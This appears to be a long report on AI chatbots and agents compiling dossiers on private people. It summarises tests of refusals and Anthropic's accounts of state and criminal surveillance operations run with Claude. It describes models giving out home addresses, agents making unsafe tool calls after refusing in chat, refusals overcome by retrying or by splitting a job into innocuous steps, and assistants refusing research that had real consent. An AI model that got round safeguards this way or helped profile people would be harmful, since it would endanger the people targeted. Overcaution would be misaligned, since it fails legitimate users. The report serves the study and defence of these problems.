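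Automated checks produce many false alarms because most requests about people are harmless. Suppose a provider receives a million requests about named people in a day, and 100 of them come from users who mean harm. A filter that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests will flag about 10,000 harmless requests along with the 90 harmful ones. If the provider banned everyone whose request was flagged, it could ban more than 100 innocent users for each guilty one. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI and Google let users appeal enforcement decisions.

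### The same words from four people

A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but a home address, which appears on every parcel sent there, may be dangerous in the hands of only one person. A rule about the information itself therefore can't separate harmful requests for an address from harmless ones. A rule about wording doesn't do much better, because people with harmless and harmful purposes could all type "What is Dana Whitlock's current home address?"

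| Who is asking | Why | What a refusal costs them |
|---|---|---|
| A process server, who delivers court papers | To serve Dana with a claim | Some time, since other records may give the address |
| An old friend | To get back in touch | Little, if the friend can write to her clinic |
| A stalker | To find her | The price of a people-search report, if one lists her, or a longer search |
| Dana | To learn what strangers can find | A chance to have the listing removed before someone uses it |

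A model can't check a user's reason for wanting information about someone, so a stalker can claim to be a process server. In its Model Spec, OpenAI therefore lets a stated purpose count against users but not in their favour. If someone announces a harmful intention, the model should refuse even help that it would otherwise give. For example, it may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but not for a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy. The rules on private information have no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

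A stalker could pretend to be Dana, so she, her friend and the process server all get the answer meant for the stalker, even though this can seem harsh towards her. In a similar case in another part of the Model Spec, a man asks the model to change his political views, and the model declines to tailor its arguments to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

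OpenAI makes a large exception for material that users supply themselves. The model should generally agree to summarise, translate, reformat or analyse it, even if it contains private details. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information and could rearrange it with other software, so the model adds very little risk.

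That reasoning works for a directory but less well for Dana's four pages. A stalker could save the pages and upload them together. He would already have every fact on them, but the model could connect them in a way he had missed. OpenAI limits the exception by barring the model from adding new disallowed content or inferring missing parts of it. But matching a nickname to a name could count either as analysing what the user provided or as inferring something that was missing, and it isn't clear from the alumni example which applies.

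### The case against refusing too much

Many people have good reasons to compile information about someone. A reporter who suspects that a councillor will profit from a new road may need to combine land records, company filings and the names of the councillor's relatives. This produces a personal dossier, just as a stalker's research does. An investor may want to know whether a founder's previous companies collapsed, and a biographer may spend years gathering details about a minister. Someone who has left a violent partner may need to know which of her details are still online.

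Providers recognise some of these uses. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the work serves a purpose those rules prohibit. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, which probably suits a newspaper better than a freelance reporter. However, an exemption does not by itself change how the model behaves. A reporter can follow Anthropic's rules and still get a refusal, because the model can't confirm that she is a reporter.

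A refusal protects people more when the information is hard to get elsewhere. If a people-search site sells Dana's address for a few dollars, a chatbot's refusal to look it up delays a stalker by minutes. Sherman accepts that people can find these sites without a chatbot, but he argues that even small savings of effort matter because chatbots reach so many people and make instructions so easy to follow. No website sells the link between Dana's running nickname and her name, so an unskilled stalker without a chatbot might take days to find it, or might never manage to. Yet OpenAI's worked examples are clearest about phone numbers and home addresses, which brokers already sell, and give the least guidance on connecting scattered facts, where a model helps a stalker most.

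A developer has to measure both how often its model refuses improper requests and how often it helps with proper ones to tell whether it has struck a reasonable balance. A model that refused every question containing a person's name would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless to the reporter, the investor and Dana.

Providers could avoid some of the guesswork by checking credentials outside the conversation. Anthropic's policy already names two programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, but neither is for investigating people. A similar programme for reporters and process servers would let them work without giving everyone the same access, but a technology company would then decide who counts as a journalist. Dana has no professional credential to show, so she might have to give the company her identity documents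 to find out what strangers can already learn about her.

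## Whether the refusals hold in tests

The simplest way to test a chatbot's refusals is to ask it where a private person lives. Journalists and researchers have tried this on most of the well-known chatbots, and the results vary with the company, the date and the kind of detail requested. Other researchers have tested agents that can search the web and use other software, and found that a model's refusals in conversation poorly predict what it will do with tools.

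### Asking for an address

In December 2025, Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported what happened when the news site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 private people and asked for their addresses. The reporters used the free web version, and the article gives no model number. Grok's answers included:

- the person's correct, current home address in 10 cases;
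- a correct but outdated home address in 7;
- a correct work address in 4;
- addresses belonging to other people, often with similar names, in a dozen;
- a flat refusal in 1.

These counts add up to 34, so one name was probably counted under two headings. Grok gave the correct home address less than a third of the time, and sometimes gave a stranger's address instead.

The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. In one case, a first name and surname produced a current home address, previous addresses, a workplace, an email address and a phone number. Sherman noticed that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker as the source of some of the home addresses, so part of what Grok supplied was already for sale. Harrison Dupré answers this kind of objection by arguing that broker sites are crowded and hard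 to read, while Grok could check their listings against social media, workplace pages and school records.

In two cases, Grok showed the reporters two lists of names and addresses, with a prompt to choose the one they preferred. Companies often use such choices as training data. If xAI does so, users who pick the list with the right address could be training Grok to give out correct addresses more often.

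xAI's terms of service forbid using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The company's model card, a document describing the model and its safeguards, mentions filters that reject certain classes of harmful request, but Futurism found that requests for personal information were not among the classes listed. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. In a follow-up article, Harrison Dupré found that Grok also gave detailed help when the request was openly about stalking, so its earlier answers were not simply a matter of giving an innocent-looking user the benefit of the doubt.

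ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests from Futurism, which didn't give their versions or say how many names its reporters tried. In Sherman's test for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published on 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unspecified version of Meta AI all refused his opening question about home addresses, even though the question named nobody. He also called for tests of models from outside the United States, such as Mistral's and DeepSeek's.

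The source of a third comparison, from May 2026, is less clear. Tech Times (2026) reported that ChatGPT returned an outdated phone number and address from an old government document, while Claude and Perplexity refused similar requests. It also reported that Gemini declined to reveal private numbers but identified contact details a journalist had already made public, and that Grok withheld phone numbers even after repeated requests. Tech Times credits these findings to MIT Technology Review. However, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes ChatGPT returning the reporter's own old details in the same way, so the ChatGPT result, and perhaps the whole comparison, probably came from Gizmodo. MIT Technology Review published an article on the subject by Eileen Guo on 13 May. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots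 Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), Guo's article covered research by the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators.

If Tech Times is right, Grok refused in May to give out a kind of information it had volunteered in December, while ChatGPT did the reverse. xAI may have tightened Grok's safeguards in between, Grok may treat phone numbers differently from addresses, or the two sets of testers may have asked about different sorts of people. Tech Times gives neither model versions nor the number of requests, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. A refusal rate describes one product at one time, and none of these tests covers the leading companies' newest models.

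### Agents with search tools

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash between July and September 2024. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, and all three models are now well out of date. The researchers ran each model without tools, with a search tool, and with a search tool plus the ability to open pages and follow links. In each setup, they told the model to list the computer science professors at ten leading universities and collect their contact details, giving it only the universities' names.

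With the full set of tools, GPT-4o found 570 of 686 professors. It collected correct email addresses 95.9% of the time, office addresses 91.2% and phone numbers 71.4%, although the researchers counted a detail as correct if any of five attempts was right. With the search tool alone, collecting one person's details took about nine seconds and cost about two cents. Claude did almost as well as GPT-4o. Gemini refused the task with or without tools, and its output included a warning that sharing such details could lead to harassment.

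It is debatable whether Gemini behaved better than GPT-4o and Claude. Universities publish professors' office numbers so that people can call them, and OpenAI's Model Spec now treats refusing to give out a mayor's office number as an error. But Kim's team worried about the collection as a whole, because criminals use such lists to write convincing fraudulent emails. On that view, GPT-4o and Claude failed because they compiled hundreds of individually harmless entries for someone who had given no reason for wanting them.

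Two of the team's other experiments are better evidence that tools weaken refusals. In one, the models had to write social media posts in the names of 50 real professors. Claude refused to write a post on one of the topics for seven of the professors when it had no web access, but wrote all 50 when it had a search tool. In the other, the models had to write deceptive emails targeting the researchers' own addresses. Without web access, every model refused to write an email asking for money or login details. Once they could search, GPT-4o and Claude wrote emails in most of the settings tested, while Gemini still refused them all. Kim and colleagues concluded that web access can itself bypass a model's safeguards, but did not isolate the reason.

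Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this effect more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each harmful request in plain chat, with tools available, and with both tools and added pressure to comply. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record, change a student's grade or send a bank transfer. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, such as a rule against sending personal data to an unapproved recipient.

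The main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat for which it made an unsafe tool call when given tools. Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

| Open-weight model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call | Same share when the instructions stressed safety |
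|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but when the models had tools, Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail. Command R looks the safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Added pressure made Qwen and Mistral worse but had little effect on the other three models. Safety reminders helped every model, though Qwen still made unsafe calls for more than a third of the requests it had refused in chat.

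None of the requests asked for a dossier, although some involved obtaining private records about patients or students. The models are smaller and older than the ones behind the leading chatbots. Only the tool versions of the prompts mentioned specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. However, *Mind the GAP*, the earlier study by Cartagena and Teixeira on which Gupta and colleagues modelled their experiment, had found the same gap between refusing in text and acting safely.

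An agent can also mishandle personal information because a tool doesn't do what its name suggests. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A simulated user gave each agent a Social Security number, which Americans use for tax and credit, said it was their own, and asked the agent to search for it online. All four refused. The user also asked each agent to save the number in a note, but the researchers had secretly replaced the note-saving tool with a web search tool of the same name. The Claude and Gemini agents used the tool without objection, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused.

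The test is weak evidence about whether a model would look up somebody else's number. Saving your own number to your own notes is a reasonable request, and the agents had no obvious way to know that the tool was fake. The number was also clearly a dummy, since its digits were in counting order. GPT-4o protected the number by refusing to handle it at all, which would irritate an honest user with a real notes tool. The test does show that an agent can refuse an action under one name and then carry it out under another.

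*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, is the study closest to compiling a real dossier. It tested a system on ten people who had agreed to take part. Given only a person's name, the system searched public sources and wrote a report with citations. The researchers ran it in February 2026 on two open-weight Qwen models. In its reports, 81% of the claims were correct, and it found 73% of the verifiable facts. A human analyst got 95% of claims right and found 93% of the facts, but took 4.2 hours per person compared with the system's 1.5. The researchers excluded data brokers, leaked data and private accounts, so a less scrupulous operator would probably have found more.

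The same team asked Claude and ChatGPT's deep research product to compile profiles from names alone, and told them that the people had consented. The researchers report that the two "often refuse", but give no refusal rate or model versions. This supports the claim that commercial guardrails hinder the compiling of dossiers. It also means the assistants often refused requests made with real permission.

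### Naming scientists from their interviews

Some of the best evidence about how refusals fail comes from the partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists that Lermen's team also used. Anthropic published them on 4 December 2025 as part of a set of 1,250 interviews with professionals. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists.

Li had a model pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24. An agent with web search then looked for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. It gave seven matches its top rating. After reading the transcripts and papers, Li accepted six and rejected the seventh, because the project described in the interview seemed not to have been published yet. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people, but some of the six were theses, which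 have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and deliberately left the details out of the paper. Typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search was "similarly successful", so the method didn't depend on programming skill. Li doesn't report how often the models refused when asked to do the whole job at once, so the paper shows that the safeguards can fail but not how much dividing the work helped.

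Li told Anthropic about the findings the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and described the redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing further. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, so they could still be harmed despite having consented.

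Lermen and colleagues later attacked the same transcripts without dividing up the task, and judged that their agent had named 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly. They describe the other 22 cases as "refusals or abstentions". An agent abstains when it has searched and found no convincing match, not because a guardrail stopped it, so the refusal rate could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two-thirds.

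The agent named somebody in 11 of the 33 cases, so at least a third of the requests weren't refused, even though they hadn't been split into smaller tasks. Lermen's success rate of 27% is close to Li's 25%. The two studies used different agents and different interviews, so the comparison can't show that splitting the task made no difference, but it suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to split it.

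In experiments by Ko and colleagues, agents identified people more often when the user explicitly asked them to. When asked to re-identify people in records constructed for the test, an agent running on GPT-5 identified the right person in 19 of 20 cases. A standing instruction to protect privacy reduced the number of identifications, but the agents also became worse at the legitimate analysis they had been asked to do.

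### Why refusals fail

A model can't verify who is asking or why, so it can help people it should refuse and refuse people it should help. In Kim's experiment with social media posts, the models wrote in a professor's name because the user falsely claimed to be that professor. Lin's team truthfully said it had consent, but the commercial assistants often refused anyway. More training can't supply the missing information, and Li lists this ambiguity among the unsolved problems.

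Dividing a job into steps can hide its purpose even when nobody lies. For example, librarians routinely find the paper that matches a description of a research project. This task becomes deanonymisation only if the description came from an interview with someone who was supposed to stay anonymous, and the model may not have that information. When a program sends each step to the model as a separate request, the model receives only what that request contains.

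Some invented numbers show how hard it is to fix this by making a model more cautious. Suppose a model refuses 90% of open requests to unmask someone, but only 2% of requests for each of four harmless-looking steps. If the refusals are independent, all four steps will succeed with probability

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

The attacker's chance of success has risen from 10% to 92%. To bring it back to 10%, the model would have to refuse each step about 44% of the time. It would then refuse students, librarians and market researchers just as often when they made the same requests for ordinary reasons.

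Lermen and colleagues still think that better refusals might provide some benefit, but account review is better placed to connect the steps.

What a model says can also differ from what it does with its tools. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on written answers. An agent uses a tool by producing a structured command with the tool's name and settings, and refusals learned in prose may not carry over to these commands.

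To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues measured the refusal direction in their five models. This is a pattern of internal activity that tends to be strong when a model refuses and weak when it complies. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, Gemma, almost entirely because Gemma stopped using its tools. The weakened pattern therefore explains only part of the problem, and strengthening it tends to make an agent less useful rather than more careful.

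### Whether refusals deter casual users

Few people who look someone up in a moment of anger or curiosity will design a four-stage system to do it. Defenders of refusals can fairly argue that a guardrail is worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined investigator. A refusal may give someone time to calm down, or getting around it may take more effort than they are willing to make.

Futurism's comparison is the best support for this argument. A person who knew only a name could get a current home address from Grok in 10 of 33 cases, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. Lin's study also supports it, because the researchers got their profiles by building a system with its own databases and search tools, which an impulsive user is unlikely to do. Kim's team also found that the models refused when a request openly named the offence, which suggests that refusals stop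 some people who are candid about what they want.

Other results suggest that refusals are only a small obstacle. Li succeeded with ordinary chatbots, and Gemini and ChatGPT told Sherman where to find addresses after he asked just one more question. Someone whom Claude refuses can also try other companies' chatbots, so the protection is only as good as the most permissive one they find.

Repeating a request can also get past a refusal, because the same model may answer differently each time. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer.

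None of these studies followed people after a refusal to see whether they gave up, rephrased the request or went to a people-search site. Providers could check this in their own records, at least for users who stayed on the same service. Until then, the argument that refusals deter people rests on the reasonable assumption that extra effort discourages some of them.

That assumption is most convincing for home addresses, which several leading chatbots have declined to give out when asked directly. It is weaker for connecting scattered facts, since Li, Lermen and Ko all got agents to identify people that way. A man who asks ChatGPT for Dana Whitlock's address may well be refused and give up. If he asks which local physiotherapist uses a particular running nickname, the tests suggest he is more likely to get an answer.

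## What happened when states and criminals brought dossier work to guarded models

Researchers who test refusals write the requests themselves. Outsiders depend mostly on the companies that run the models to learn what police forces and criminals ask for, because the records are on those companies' servers. The most detailed account is the threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to weapons design. Several involved compiling dossiers, and the people behind those used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

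| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dossiers on religious leaders | A group aligned with the Chinese government; one user claimed to be a state information security officer | None given |
| "Stability maintenance" reports | Users linked to city police and state security in China | None given |
| Monitoring of news and dissidents | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
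| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Case files on Iranians | Two units tied to Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces | High |
| Profiles of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or someone acting for it | None given |
| Files on European lawmakers and UN experts | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High |
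| Doxxing site | One French-speaking political hacker | None given |
| Searchable stolen records | A French-speaking suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | None given |

Some of these confidence ratings apply to only part of an attribution. In the Syrian case, Anthropic has low confidence that the user was a contractor and not a state security officer, but it describes the operation without hedging as aligned with the Chinese government.

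### Clergy, petitioners and protesters

Operators used the religious-affairs accounts for the kind of work a government research desk does. One operator gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in Chinese-language templates on senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists in exile, and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Each template covered the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and their *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handle", a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The operator also collected birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates, social media handles, and floor plans of places of worship.

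The operation profiled a cardinal, whose life story is easy to find without a language model. It also profiled private citizens and teachers, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Their details were probably as scattered as Dana Whitlock's. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) lists the International Campaign for Tibet and Students for a Free Tibet among the targets.

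Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. In its overview, it writes that a unit once made up of many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The company doesn't explain how it knows the unit's earlier size, and it doesn't repeat the monthly figure in its detailed account of the case.

Anthropic found three users doing "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to follow politically sensitive incidents online, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors. The unit also monitored "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an overseas account that publishes protest footage and censored news from China.

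A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this scouting the most serious part of the three cases. The bureau then wrote a manual of its methods for other staff.

The third user, linked to a police academy, asked Claude to process a weekly stability-maintenance report. Claude refused at first, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens. The police were to stop some from delivering petitions to the authorities, summon others for coercive "talks", and watch the movements and communications of still others. The user may have supplied the names, in which case Claude didn't find anyone, but it still helped turn a list of people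 into a plan for acting against them.

Anthropic acknowledged that the refusal was correct and that further prompting overcame it. In another of the three cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

A separate contractor built an automated system that took in 15 to 30 or more news articles a day. Claude scored the articles by political sensitivity, listed activists, minorities and religious groups as threats to stability, and sometimes recommended measures that only a government could carry out.

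A model usually can't tell why a user wants information about someone, but these users made little effort to hide their purpose. The contractor told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, and the security bureau's manual contained a similar instruction. The religious-affairs operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint". These instructions gave the model enough information to refuse much of the work under Anthropic's ban on surveillance without consent. These failures are therefore harder to excuse than a failure to recognize a stalker posing as an old friend.

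### Profiles of possible informants

In the Syrian operation, the user was interested in Uyghurs who had joined units of the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority from China's Xinjiang region, and China regards these units as terrorist groups. The user had used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to turn them into structured records in Chinese.

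Claude helped match people's identities across platforms and map who knew whom. It also profiled people by what might make them open to an approach, such as money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. The user especially looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

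The user then tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to the armed units, offering them money for information. The user spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and gave advice during the conversations. It refused several requests, including some for help with covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, but by then it had already helped choose whom to approach and what to say.

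The same user planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*, and to flood platforms with complaints about them. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone carried out the plan.

### Software for case files

The two Iranian units wanted Claude mainly for programming. Both supplied data to a central system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". One unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. With Claude's help, it built a web interface for Arman, analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from them.

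The other unit, based in Qom, had Claude write tools that linked phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users. A unit member was already using the extension when Anthropic intervened.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many requests for surveillance software. A programming request may not name anyone or mention dissidents, and code that connects database records looks much the same in a shop's customer system as in a police file. Once the software is finished, it can process thousands of people without using the model again, so the model can't refuse each dossier as it could if it compiled them one at a time. The 39 accounts also suggest that Claude didn't consistently refuse profiling, since picking opponents out of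 a mass of tweets is a form of profiling.

Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a different Iranian user, who built spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller requests, which fits the experiments on task decomposition. The refusal rate comes from one user's requests for hacking tools, so it doesn't show how often Claude refuses to compile dossiers.

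Another user with links to Iran built an automated system that started from an existing list of names and profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic does not mention any refusals in this case.

### Commercial and political clients

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance product for sale, probably to customers in the Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude returned the authors' likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, rural, clerical, military, young or diaspora), with confidence ratings. The output resembles what AutoProfiler produced in the experiments by Du and colleagues, but here the results went into briefings in formal Arabic, laid out like government reports.

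The user also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. According to a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, a leaked S2T brochure advertised using fake accounts to enter private chat groups, followed by phishing and hacking devices. Anthropic found the product at a pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used those later steps on real targets.

Users also compiled dossiers in operations that Anthropic classes as political influence campaigns. The Emirati user compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. In the Central African Republic, a user linked to Russian state propaganda kept updated records on opposition politicians. Claude refused to help that user name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act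 against them.

Opposition groups did similar work. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled movement opposed to the Iranian government, collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They had Claude impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. If a file like this leaked, it could be as dangerous to the people in it as one compiled by the government.

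### Search engines for stolen data

Anthropic (2025) reported in August of that year that criminals were using AI to profile victims and analyse stolen data. By 2026, criminals were using Claude to build search services for other people to use.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. One attack on a platform for managing political campaigns yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

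The hacker then built a doxxing site on the dark web called fafsearch. It combined the newly stolen files with data from older leaks, including national health identifiers and justice system records, for a total of tens of millions of rows. Visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. According to Anthropic, one person created the entire platform.

The second service came from a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. The shop supplied cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses. The software behind it also made several leaked French datasets searchable, including about 400,000 telecom customer records with bank account numbers.

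These services needed little of the inference that Lermen's team tested. A model that compares two pieces of writing can only estimate whether the same person wrote them, while a shared identity number or phone number is almost enough to confirm that two records belong to the same person. The hard part was the engineering, so training a model to recognise clues about identity in forum posts would not have prevented either service.

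Anthropic reports no refusals in its accounts of fafsearch and the card shop.

### What the bans achieved

Anthropic writes that it banned the accounts in every surveillance case. It also added what it learned to its detection systems and, where an operation reached beyond Claude, shared information with other companies and the authorities. Such sharing can work. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an unrelated propaganda operation in Kenya.

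Banning an account stops its user from getting more help from Claude through it, but the user keeps any finished dossiers and any software on their own computers. An earlier ban can therefore prevent more harm. The ban on the S2T account may have prevented most of the harm because the product was still in its pilot stage. The bans on 16 Iranian accounts came after the browser extension was in use, and those on the religious-affairs accounts came after the operator had produced many dossiers. In Mali, a surveillance system that a consultant had designed with Claude was already running on local models.

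Account enforcement was even weaker against the hacker behind fafsearch, who for a month used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but the provider's records first identify the customer it was stolen from. Anthropic doesn't say whether fafsearch has gone offline.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open-source models when safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. He also thinks AI has made state surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target. If so, a provider that pushes a security bureau onto a weaker model may make each dossier slower or more expensive to produce, but the bureau will keep looking for the same people.

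### OpenAI's surveillance cases

In February 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an operation linked to China had used AI models to build a surveillance tool, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The tool monitored social media posts in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese security services in real time. The Iranian units used Claude in a similar way, to help build a surveillance system.

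In the 2026 case, a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. The official described colleagues who posed as US immigration officers to warn a dissident in America that their public statements had broken the law. Others used forged US county court papers to try to get a dissident's social media account taken down.

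ChatGPT was not essential to the campaign, since other tools generated much of its content. Banning the official took away little more than a place to keep notes, and OpenAI lost a source of information about the campaign. OpenAI might have found more victims by continuing to watch the account, but that would have meant continuing to help the official.

The official also asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later in October 2025, hashtags attacking her appeared on a forum for Japanese graphic artists, with complaints about US tariffs that matched the requested plan. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* cites an Axios report that the campaign went ahead, probably with Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. This was a smear campaign, but someone refused help with a dossier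 could also switch to a model they run themselves.

### The Citizen Lab proposals

Several of these operations were digital transnational repression, in which governments use technology to intimidate and silence critics abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, a commentary published on the website Just Security on 12 October, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to do more to curb this repression. All three are researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance.

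The anoni.net community welcomes the operational detail in Anthropic's report because earlier warnings had mostly extrapolated from what models could do. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the community's detailed summary, recommends that companies treat transnational repression as a separate threat category and improve their disclosure, their detection and refusal of harmful requests, and their preservation of evidence.

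For detection, they advise companies to look for accounts that combine social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and inference of their political views, rather than rely on keywords associated with repression. Each activity has ordinary uses, but the combination would be a strong warning sign if it were rare. For example, if each appeared independently in 1% of accounts, all four would appear together in only one account in 100 million.

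The four signs aren't independent, though. A reporter who investigates a militia may monitor its members' posts, work out where they took their photographs and note their politics. Profiling of vulnerabilities is probably the best way to tell a reporter from a malicious user, since a reporter has less reason to list which members are in debt. The user in the Syrian operation showed all four signs. The Qom unit might have escaped notice, because it asked Claude mostly for code and did its profiling elsewhere.

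The researchers also want companies to warn the people an operation targets. Google and Apple already notify their own users about state-backed attacks, but the subject of a dossier compiled with Claude may never have used Claude, and Anthropic may have no way to contact them. The researchers therefore propose notifying whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand.

A specific warning could be useful. Organisers of the Vancouver march might have changed the route if they had known that a security bureau was asking about it. A vague notice could frighten people without helping them, and in earlier interviews the researchers found that digital threats already lead exiles to censor themselves and withdraw from activism. Anthropic published its surveillance cases in September, at least a month after it stopped the last of them and up to eight months after the first. It mentions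 contacting victims in the ShinyHunters case, but only partners and authorities in the surveillance cases. HRIC has likewise asked platforms to inform the public promptly.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that a search had found no public responses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

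Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel examples and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are not evidence that refusals usually fail. Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful requests that people made or the number that the model answered, and both are needed to calculate a failure rate.

The misuse cases a provider publishes don't show how often refusals work. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help them spy on someone, and refusals stop 900 of them. The provider detects 20 of the other 100 and publishes the eight most striking cases. If refusals stopped only 100 people, the provider might still detect 20 of the rest and publish the same eight cases. Readers would see the same report whether refusals worked 90% of the time or 10%. Someone who gave up after a single refusal would be unlikely to appear in it either way.

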